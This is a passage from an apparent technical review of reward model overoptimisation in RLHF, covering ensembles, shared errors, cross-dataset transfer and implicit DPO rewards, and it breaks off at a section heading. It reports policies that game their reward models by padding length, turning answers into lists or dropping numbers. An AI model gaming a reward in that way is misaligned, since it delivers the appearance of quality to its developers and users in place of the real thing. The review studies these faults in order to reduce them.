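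Eisenstein and colleagues built five-member ensembles of reward models that either had different pretraining seeds or shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning seed. They judged the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. With best-of-64 on TL;DR and 3-billion-parameter reward models, the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for an ensemble of pretraining seeds. At 770 million parameters the figures were 79.2%, 81.4% and 85.0%, so five smaller models with different pretraining seeds did about as well together as a single model four times the size of each.

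These ensembles used the mean of their members' rewards, which usually performed best or close to it. More cautious ways of combining the rewards did slightly better only for the smaller reward models on TL;DR.

The differences were larger with reinforcement learning, which moves the policy further than best-of-64 does. The next table shows the larger model's average score on TL;DR as the KL penalty weakens from left to right.

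| Reward used in training | 220M, penalty 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 770M, penalty 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Five pretraining seeds | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

At 770 million parameters, only the ensemble of reward models pretrained with different seeds still gained from the weakest penalty. At 220 million, every option led to overoptimisation, although this ensemble lost the least.

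The likely reason is that fine-tuning changes a model much less than pretraining does. In the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, a new fine-tuning seed changed only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. All members therefore start with the same way of representing text, and they tend to extrapolate alike on unfamiliar answers. The Llama and Gemma comparison described earlier also traced differences between reward models to pretraining. However, pretraining five models costs far more than fine-tuning one model five times.

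The judge in these tests was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it may have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on that data. This second judge also preferred the results of ensembles to those of single models, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on helpfulness with best-of-32. Its judgements also showed more cases in which stronger optimisation made answers worse.

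### Faults that survived every ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the trained policies wrote. They compared policies trained against an ensemble of pretraining seeds, using the mean, with policies trained against each member alone. The same habits appeared in both:

- On helpfulness, about half of the answers became lists. In the preference data only about 8% of answers were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
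- TL;DR summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter and left out more of the numbers. A summary that claims less is easier to support, which may be why ensembles brought little improvement on this task.

People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and optimisation pushed both well beyond anything in the data. They had shown no clear preference for lists, but three of the five reward models each separately pushed their policies towards using them. Different pretraining seeds did not prevent this, perhaps because all five models had the same architecture and learned from the same kind of text.

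Disagreement between reward models is also an unreliable warning of error. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well for borderline cases but were overconfident far from the training data. Optimisation moves a policy's answers far from that data.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared error limits an ensemble. If J members have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their mean is

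$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging five reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance from σ², the variance of one model, to a fifth of that. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6σ², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5σ². The upper bound on how much best-of-n overrates the answer it picks grows with the square root of the product of this variance and log n. At a correlation of 0.5, five models picking from 1,000 samples have the same bound as one model picking from about 63.

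They also prove that the members' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the members share. If every model overrates lists by three points, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were three points better, so only outside evidence of quality can distinguish the two cases.

In one test, a panel of four judges reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would. The true figure may be higher, because error was measured against another learned judge, and that judge's noise looks like an error shared by all four. A second test avoided this noise by using school mathematics problems with known answers. A 360-million-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems, and at least one solution was correct for 37% of the problems. The solution with the highest mean score from five judges was correct for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than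 single judges managed on average. None of the more elaborate rules for combining scores clearly beat the mean.

### Why Coste and colleagues found larger benefits

Coste and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In a synthetic setup, they combined the members' rewards using the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model when labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were flipped. The minimum and the variance-penalised mean did not overoptimise, but the plain mean did when labels were noisy.

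Under PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong. In one test, the gold score held steady for 10,000 training steps.

The difference is probably partly due to the kind of error in the labels. Random label flips seem to produce mistakes that vary between ensemble members, which the ensemble can correct. In the PPO runs with noisy labels, disagreement between members started much higher than with clean labels, then grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only 20% with the variance penalty. The policy optimising the mean was evidently finding answers that only some members overrated. Human labels also contain consistent tendencies, such as a slight preference for length, which every member can learn.

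How each team measured success also matters. Coste and colleagues used a gold model, which may have shared some of the proxies' faults. Eisenstein and colleagues counted lists and measured length directly, so they could detect a fault even when every reward model rewarded it. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence at every penalty strength, while Coste and colleagues mostly trained for 3,000 steps. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

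A later synthetic experiment suggests that ensembles that need less compute can work in such a setting. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used a single 1.3-billion-parameter model with three output layers and reached a gold score similar to that of three separate reward models. But ensemble members that share nearly all their weights are even less likely than separate models to avoid a common fault.

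### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer reward models still vary with the random seed. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models from Gemma-2B-IT with identical data and settings, and their scores for the same answer about the creator of Superman varied widely. Some of that variation may come from each model's arbitrary zero point, so raw scores may overstate the disagreement. Accuracy doesn't depend on the zero point, but an overall average can hide large differences on particular kinds of question. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), overall accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 varied by only about 0.011 across five seeds, but accuracy in one category that requires subtle distinctions varied by 0.072.

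Banerjee and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty on answers whose scores varied more between ensemble members. They trained 80 policies this way and 80 with ordinary PPO for each combination of policy and reward model, including GPT-2 with the ten-member ensemble. The policies trained with the adjusted penalty gave more consistent results. Their theory also shows that the method lowers the risk of ending up with a policy worse than the starting one, but it assumes that each answer's error is independent and averages zero, which is not true if the reward models all overrate answers with lists.

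There are now alternatives to ensembles that need only one reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the weights of the reward model's output layer would have to change to move an answer's reward from above its group's average to below it, or the reverse. Training then counts an answer less if a small change would be enough. In most settings with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, this method beat the baselines, including an ensemble with a variance penalty. A synthetic gold model again judged the results.

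Another approach tries to stop the reward model from learning the fault. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted a fault by adding a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in HH-RLHF. They then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on the altered data. At test time, they added the phrase to 30% of preferred answers and 30% of rejected ones. An ordinary reward model trained on the altered data was 11.4 points less accurate on held-out HH-RLHF pairs than one trained on clean data. Training an ensemble on the altered data would have encouraged every member to reward the phrase.

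Yang and colleagues divided the model's internal representation into two parts, computed the reward from only one of them, and trained the other to carry no information about which answer people preferred. With this design the loss was 1.7 points. Their main comparisons did not include an ensemble. Also, a phrase the experimenters planted is simpler than the habits Eisenstein and colleagues found in real preference data.

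## Reward models trained on one dataset and tested on another

Reward models that differ only in their random seeds disagree about new answers. Training them on different datasets also changes the prompts, answers and labellers, any of which can increase the disagreement. To measure the effect of the dataset, researchers train one reward model per dataset and test each on held-out preference pairs from every dataset.

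### A small example with jokes

Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, trained models to predict which of two jokes people would prefer. The preferences came from votes on Reddit jokes, labels from assessors hired through Scale AI, and about 2,500 comparisons of machine-written one-liners from a website called Humor Arena. Their models were simpler than the usual reward model. A language model compared the two jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay and exaggeration, and a regression learned a weight for each feature. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

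| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83 | 52 | 51 |
| Scale AI | 72 | 64 | 66 |
| Humor Arena | 61 | 61 | 77 |

The Reddit model had the best score on its own data and did little better than guessing on the other two sources. The Scale AI model had the worst score on its own data, lower than its score on the Reddit data. This can happen because accuracy depends on the test labels as well as the model, and no model can predict very noisy labels well.

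A fairer comparison is with a model trained on the test source. On Reddit, the Reddit model beat chance by 33 points and the Scale AI model by 22. On Scale AI, the Scale AI model beat chance by 14 points and the Reddit model by only 2. The Scale AI model therefore transferred better than the Reddit model, even after allowing for how predictable each set of labels is.

An invented example shows how this asymmetry can arise. In dataset A, the preferred joke has the clearer punchline in 70% of pairs and the more popular topic in 85%. In dataset B, the preferred joke also has the clearer punchline in 70% of pairs, but topic makes no difference. A model trained on A does best by following topic, so it scores 85% on A and 50% on B. A model trained on B follows punchlines and scores 70% on both.

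Something similar may explain the Reddit results. Tikhonov and Ivanov say the Reddit jokes have strong patterns in topic and style, and warn that votes can also reflect when a joke appeared and how many people saw it. A model that learned those patterns would gain accuracy only on Reddit.

### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain accuracy on new pairs with two quantities, margin and connectivity. The margin is the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt:

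$$\Delta_r = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$$

If the true margin between two responses is 3, a reward model's estimate of it can be off by anything less than 3 and the model will still rank the pair correctly. The larger the true margin, the larger the error can be without changing the ranking.

Connectivity measures how tightly the training comparisons constrain the scores on the test comparisons. Take any two scoring functions f and g that the model could have learned. Their margins will differ by some amount on the training pairs and by some amount on the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest ratio between the two that any choice of f and g can produce:

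$$\lambda = \min_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\left[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\right]}$$

When λ is small, two functions can agree almost perfectly on the training data and disagree widely on the test data. The value of λ thus measures the underspecification that Eisenstein and colleagues described.

Suppose a reward model uses only two unrelated features of an answer, its safety and its factual detail. The average squared difference between the two answers in a training pair is 1 for safety and 0.01 for detail. In the test pairs, it is 0.1 for safety and 1 for detail. The training-to-test ratios are therefore 10 for safety and 0.01 for detail, so connectivity is 0.01. Two reward models that differ only in the weight they give to detail will look nearly identical in training, but their squared disagreement will be 100 times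 as large on the test pairs.

The two quantities combine into a lower limit on accuracy. Let E be the average squared error of the learned margin on pairs like those in training. In simplified form, for any threshold k,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\left(|\Delta_{\text{true}}| \ge k\right) - \frac{E}{k^2\lambda}$$

The reward model can misrank a pair only if the true margin is below k or the learned margin is wrong by at least k. The first term covers the pairs with small true margins. For the other pairs, the definition of λ implies that the average squared error on the test data is at most E/λ, so by Markov's inequality, the share of pairs with an error of k or more is at most E/(k²λ). The argument assumes that the true scoring function is among those the model could learn.

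For example, suppose 95% of test pairs have a true margin of at least 2, and E is 0.04. The formula then guarantees an accuracy of at least 93% when connectivity is 0.5 and at least 75% when it is 0.05, but gives no guarantee when it is 0.01. The true margins are the same in all three cases, so large margins alone do not guarantee good transfer.

This is a worst-case guarantee, so a model with low connectivity may still do well. In synthetic experiments with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues found that accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Connectivity fell more than a hundredfold when the comparisons concentrated on the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring items. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity improved accuracy only when the true margins were large enough.

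### Four datasets tested on UltraFeedback

To test the theory on real preferences, Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear output layer to produce the reward on top of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, whose own weights they left unchanged. They trained a separate layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets: HH-RLHF, SHP, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which compares safer answers with less safe ones. They tested every model on the same UltraFeedback pairs.

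| Training dataset | Margin | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had larger margins than the SHP model but were about four points less accurate. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to subject matter, since those two datasets emphasise safety and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. UltraFeedback had lower connectivity than SHP but produced the most accurate model, which they attribute to its larger margins.

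The table shows the trained models' margins, but the theory is about true margins, which nobody can observe directly. A reward model can score two answers very differently and still rank them in the wrong order. The margin also depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect accuracy.

The table is weaker evidence that connectivity predicts accuracy than that margin is not enough to predict it. Four datasets are few for testing a two-factor explanation, and HH-RLHF had about four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF with roughly the same accuracy. The connectivity values are also useful only for comparing the datasets with each other. By definition, a dataset has a connectivity of 1 to pairs from the same distribution, but the measured value for UltraFeedback was about 0.0009.

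Skywork-Reward-V2, another reward model built on Llama 3.1, supplied the test labels. These accuracies therefore measure agreement with a related model, which may differ from agreement with people. But *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also found an advantage to training on data from the test dataset. It trained reward models on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and a Skywork dataset and tested them on all three, and the model trained on the matching dataset usually did best.

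### Gains that did not carry over evenly

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked whether an improvement on one dataset carries over to others. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one, as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The small model (the teacher) learned from the original labels on half of a dataset and then labelled the other half. The larger model (the student) learned only from the teacher's labels.

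Le and colleagues crossed three helpfulness datasets with each other and, separately, three harmlessness datasets. The teachers had 1 billion parameters (Llama) or 1.7 billion (Qwen), and the students had 8 billion. The next table shows the Llama students' accuracy on helpfulness, with the gain over their teachers in brackets. Anthropic Helpful is the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and HelpSteer3 contains graded preferences from several annotators per pair.

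| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.7% (+1.7) | 54.4% (+1.5) | 68.7% (+4.8) |
| Anthropic Helpful | 68.9% (+4.6) | 72.6% (+3.1) | 70.5% (+5.0) |
| UltraFeedback | 70.3% (+5.8) | 62.7% (+0.6) | 76.7% (+1.7) |

All these students outscored their teachers on every dataset tested, but a student's gain on its own training dataset poorly predicted its gain on the others. The UltraFeedback student gained 1.7 points on UltraFeedback, 5.8 on HelpSteer3 and only 0.6 on Anthropic Helpful. Results varied even more with a training method that encourages confident predictions. With this method, a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 lost 2.1 points on that dataset and gained 8.1 on Anthropic Helpful. A Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF gained 1.2 points on that dataset and lost 0.4 on Anthropic's harmlessness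 data, though the loss is within the variation between seeds.

The teachers' mistakes explain little of the poor transfer. On new datasets, the ordinary students were on average 6.4 points less accurate than 8-billion-parameter models trained on those datasets' own labels. Students trained on their own dataset's original labels would still have been 5.2 points behind. For instance, the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels ranked 61.0% of Anthropic Helpful pairs correctly, compared with 72.6% for the model trained on Anthropic Helpful's.

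Transfer was asymmetric here too. With original labels, the Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.3% on that dataset and 64.9% on Anthropic's harmlessness data. The model trained on Anthropic's data scored 72.5% on Anthropic's data but 92.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF, higher than the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. The pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF seem comparatively easy to rank, and training on them seems to prepare a model less well for harder cases.

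Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset damages general features learned in pretraining, so they added a penalty for moving the student's internal representation of an answer away from the pretrained model's. This raised the HelpSteer3 student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2% and also improved its score on HelpSteer3 itself. But the average gap on new datasets fell only from 6.4 to 5.5 points. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 still did worse than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful, so preserving pretrained features solves only part of the problem.

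### What a reward model can learn instead of quality

Length is the best-known shortcut. In the datasets that Le and colleagues used, the longer answer was preferred in 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs, but in only 38% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 34% of pairs in RAIL, a dataset built on responsible-AI criteria. A rule that always picks the longer answer would beat chance on the first dataset and do much worse than chance on the other two.

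Ordinary accuracy does not always show that a reward model has come to rely more on such a rule. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of HH-RLHF's training pairs, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The smaller model's average margin on clean test pairs halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. But the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

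The Bradley-Terry model explains why margin falls faster than accuracy. If 90% of people prefer A to B, the correct score gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. Swapping 20% of labels at random reduces A's share to 74%, and the gap that fits those labels is ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. The gap has more than halved, but A still scores higher. When gaps are smaller, a modest error from another source is more likely to reverse the order.

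The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original preference labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped. With half swapped, the rank correlation was 0.39, even though the labels then carried no information about which answer was better. This correlation cannot reflect a preference in the labels, so it presumably came from the pretrained model or its architecture.

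Wu also used the damaged reward models for best-of-n selection from up to 64 answers. The selected answer's score on the damaged model rose with n at every level of corruption, as expected when taking the maximum of a larger sample. With half the labels swapped, the selected answer's score on a model trained on clean labels did not improve as n rose. The clean model also slightly preferred longer answers, so this test may miss some of the harm.

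Heavier damage showed up to some extent in accuracy, which fell by 4.5 points, about a quarter of the smaller model's margin above chance. But a developer with no clean model for comparison could easily miss that drop, and would almost certainly miss the effect of 10% corruption.

Reward models that score answers about images allow a clearer test for shortcuts, because experimenters can remove the image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter models of this kind, each on one of three datasets (VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V). Average accuracy was 91.4% on the dataset a model was trained on and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on that dataset and as low as 47.8% on the others.

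Models trained and tested without any images scored 85.4%, 99.5% and 85.5% on their own datasets, about one point lower on average than models given the images. Evidently, the text alone was enough to identify the preferred answer. In POVID, the rejected answers are standard answers with false details inserted, so a model can learn to penalise irrelevant description without using the image.

Li and colleagues then balanced the test sets so that preferred answers were neither longer nor shorter than rejected ones overall. The text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly, so they had learned more than a preference for a certain length. On new datasets, the models with access to images were on average 39.5 points more accurate on pairs that a text-only model ranked correctly than on pairs it got wrong.

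Giving more weight in training to pairs that the text-only model got wrong raised average accuracy on new datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%. This is good evidence that the shortcut caused part of the failure. This method is harder to apply to ordinary reward models, because the text contains both the shortcuts and the evidence of quality.

### Shifts in prompts, answers and standards

A new dataset can differ from the training data in its prompts, its answers or its labellers' standards. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) separates prompt shift, where the test prompts are of a different kind, from response shift, where the kind of prompt is the same but the answers come from another source. Using a chat reward model to judge answers to programming questions involves a prompt shift, while optimising a policy produces a response shift.

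LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a small DeBERTa reward model on English posts with pairs of summaries, then translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% with everything in English, 70.3% with translated posts, 65.7% with translated summaries and 64.4% with both translated. The labels stayed the same, so a change in the standards for judging summaries cannot explain the drop, although translation may have altered the quality of some summaries. The model was also more overconfident about translated summaries. Translation is an unusual kind of distribution shift, and larger multilingual models might handle it better.

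A reward model may also score poorly on a second dataset because the labellers there had different standards, even if it learned the preferences of its own labellers correctly. Suppose two groups of labellers disagree about which answer is better in 30% of pairs. A perfect model of one group's preferences would score only 70% on the other group's labels.

Disagreement on this scale is realistic. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with at least three annotators per pair and found that preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters on which people can reasonably differ, such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt. When Wu asked 50 online workers to judge pairs from HH-RLHF, they agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so a model that reproduced their choices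 exactly would score barely above chance on those labels.

Standard reward models do not show which pairs of answers annotators disagreed on. Zhang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models and found that the score gaps between answers were similar whether annotators agreed or disagreed, even when they trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote. Models that predict a distribution of rewards for each answer, which can represent disagreement, were better at identifying the contested pairs.

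Researchers can't separate a reward model's errors from differences in standards unless both datasets' annotators label the same pairs, and most tests across datasets lack such labels. HelpSteer3's preferred answers average 389 tokens and Anthropic Helpful's average 56, and the two datasets also differ in their prompts and labelling instructions. Some of the HelpSteer3 student's fall from 75.7% to 54.4% may therefore reflect different standards for a helpful answer.

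## Whether the reward implicit in a DPO model transfers better

The cross-dataset results so far come from explicit reward models. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues trained explicit reward models and DPO policies on the same data, then tested the explicit rewards and the policies' implicit rewards, β log(π/π_ref), on new datasets. Both lost a lot of accuracy, and the implicit reward lost somewhat more.

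### The same pairs, two kinds of reward

Lin and colleagues trained explicit reward models and DPO policies from three instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B). They trained each on one dataset (Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback), with three random seeds. They then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five others: the two remaining training datasets, Nectar, TL;DR and WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between answers to questions from a Reddit forum. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

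| Model | Trained on | Own dataset: explicit | Own dataset: implicit | Five others: explicit | Five others: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Chatbot Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Chatbot Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
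| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Chatbot Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

Averaged over the nine rows, explicit and implicit rewards are about equally accurate on their own dataset (76.6% and 76.7%). On the other datasets, accuracy falls by about 10 points for explicit rewards, to 66.3%, and by about 13 points for implicit ones, to 63.5%. The change of dataset therefore affected accuracy far more than the choice between explicit and implicit rewards.

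The explicit reward model transfers slightly but consistently better than the implicit reward. It scored higher in 52% of the comparisons on its training dataset and in more than 90% of those on other datasets. In every row, it was ahead overall on the other datasets, even when it was behind on its training dataset. With Gemma-7B and HH-RLHF, the implicit reward led by 3.6 points on HH-RLHF but trailed by 2.0 on the other datasets, so a developer who compared the two only on held-out HH-RLHF pairs would have picked the implicit reward, which transferred worse.

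Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward model falls short of the explicit one by 3% on average and 7% at most. They give results for individual test sets only for Gemma-2B, where the largest gap is 5 points. The next table shows the explicit model's lead in points, with the model's own dataset in brackets.

| Trained on | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar | WebGPT | TL;DR |
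|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | (1.3) | 1.8 | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| HH-RLHF | 4.7 | (−0.3) | 3.8 | 5.0 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 3.2 | 1.2 | (3.5) | 4.3 | 4.9 | 1.8 |

The implicit reward did better in four of the 15 transfers, never by much. Two of those four were from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback and Nectar, which also consist of general chat. It trailed most, by about 5 points each time, from HH-RLHF to Nectar, from HH-RLHF to Chatbot Arena and from UltraFeedback to WebGPT. Lin and colleagues count the transfers from HH-RLHF as heavy shifts, because both the prompts and the answers change. Differences of about a point mean little here, because averages calculated from these figures differ by about that much from the Gemma-2B averages in the first table.

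The training settings leave some doubt about this comparison. Lin and colleagues chose them separately for each method by accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and so trained explicit reward models for one pass over the data and DPO for two. Settings that suit one dataset may not transfer best, and the second pass could have made the implicit reward less accurate on new data.

### Changing only the prompts or only the answers

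Moving to another dataset changes both the prompts and the answers, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately, using Gemma-2B. To shift the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, which the same labellers had judged. To shift the answers, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on its validation prompts with new answers from two versions of Llama 3 8B, one of which had been through several rounds of DPO. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs by the procedure used to build UltraFeedback.

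The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one in both tests. The result for new answers matters more for overoptimisation, because a policy in training keeps producing answers that nobody has compared.

### Using each reward to label new answers

A developer who trains a policy with DPO and stops there never uses the implicit reward to score answers, so if it ranks them poorly, that may do no direct harm. The rankings matter in iterative DPO, which samples new answers from the policy, labels them with a reward and trains again.

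Lin and colleagues used Gemma-2B to train a DPO policy and an explicit reward model on UltraFeedback, then ran two further rounds of DPO. In each round, the current policy wrote eight answers to every prompt in a new set. One version of the experiment scored these answers with the explicit model, and the other with the first DPO policy's implicit reward. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became the preferred and rejected answers for the next stage of DPO. The table shows length-adjusted win rates, in per cent, on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

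| Reward that labels the answers | Original model | After ordinary DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

The two rounds added 3.8 points with the explicit reward and 1.0 with the implicit one. Both rewards came from the same UltraFeedback pairs, so the difference must come from how each reward scored answers outside those pairs, or from chance. This is one run of one small model, and the paper gives no error margins for it.

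The implicit reward has the advantage of needing no extra training once the DPO policy exists. Lin and colleagues trained an explicit 2-billion-parameter reward model in about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, which is a modest amount of compute if the explicit model's gain holds up.

### Why the implicit reward follows the wording

The two rewards can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. They differ only in how they turn the model's computations into a score, and why that would affect transfer is not obvious. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026) attributes the gap to the particular words in an answer.

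A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, called the hidden representation, for the text up to each point. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. An explicit reward model takes the vector h for the prompt and the whole answer and multiplies it by a learned vector of weights u, so the reward is u·h. Suppose only u changes during training. One small step on a pair with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻ then changes the reward of any other answer by

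$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\; h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h^{+} - h^{-})$$

Here η is the step size, and g is a positive number that is larger when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The words of the new answer affect the change in reward only through the answer's vector. The reward rises if that vector is closer to the preferred answer's vector than to the rejected answer's.

For example, a prompt might ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with "yes" as the preferred answer and "no" as the rejected one. Suppose the vectors for "yes" and "no" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those for "absolutely" and "nope" are (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8). A training step on "yes" and "no" changes the reward for "absolutely" in proportion to 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the reward for "nope" in proportion to 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. The explicit model therefore learns to score "absolutely" above "nope", even though neither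 word was in the training pair.

The implicit reward is built from probabilities. To predict the next token, a language model keeps a separate output vector for every token in its vocabulary, multiplies each by the hidden representation of the text so far, and converts the results into probabilities. If only these output vectors can change, DPO on the pair "yes" and "no" changes the vectors for those two tokens and no others. Suppose the four words start out equally likely, and training raises the raw score of "yes" by 2 and lowers that of "no" by 2. With β = 1, the result is:

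| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 25% | 77.6% | 1.13 |
| no | 25% | 1.4% | −2.87 |
| absolutely | 25% | 10.5% | −0.87 |
| nope | 25% | 10.5% | −0.87 |

The implicit reward gives no basis for ranking "absolutely" above "nope". Training has also lowered the score of "absolutely", even though it means the same as the preferred answer, "yes", because probabilities add up to one and "yes" took a larger share. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers and fixed hidden representations, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank such pairs correctly if the hidden representations separate good answers from bad ones.

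In longer answers, the implicit reward can do worse than guess. Each token a in the new answer interacts with each token b in the preferred training answer. The size of the effect depends on how similar the hidden representations of the preceding text are, and its direction on a coefficient between −2 and 2:

$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[a=b] \;-\; \pi(a \mid c_b) \;-\; \pi(b \mid c_a) \;+\; \sum_v \pi(v \mid c_a)\,\pi(v \mid c_b)$$

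The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, c_a and c_b are the texts that come before a and b, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the preferred answer contains "sure", and "sure" and "absolutely" are each 50% likely in both contexts. If the new answer also continues with "sure", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the reward goes up. If it continues with "absolutely", the coefficient is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the reward goes down. Making one word more likely takes probability from others that fit equally well in the same place, so training can lower the reward of a close paraphrase of a preferred answer. For rejected answers the signs are reversed, so a paraphrase of a bad answer can gain reward.

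The derivation holds the hidden representations fixed, while real training changes them too. Razin and colleagues therefore trained all the weights in their experiments.

### A test with eight sentences

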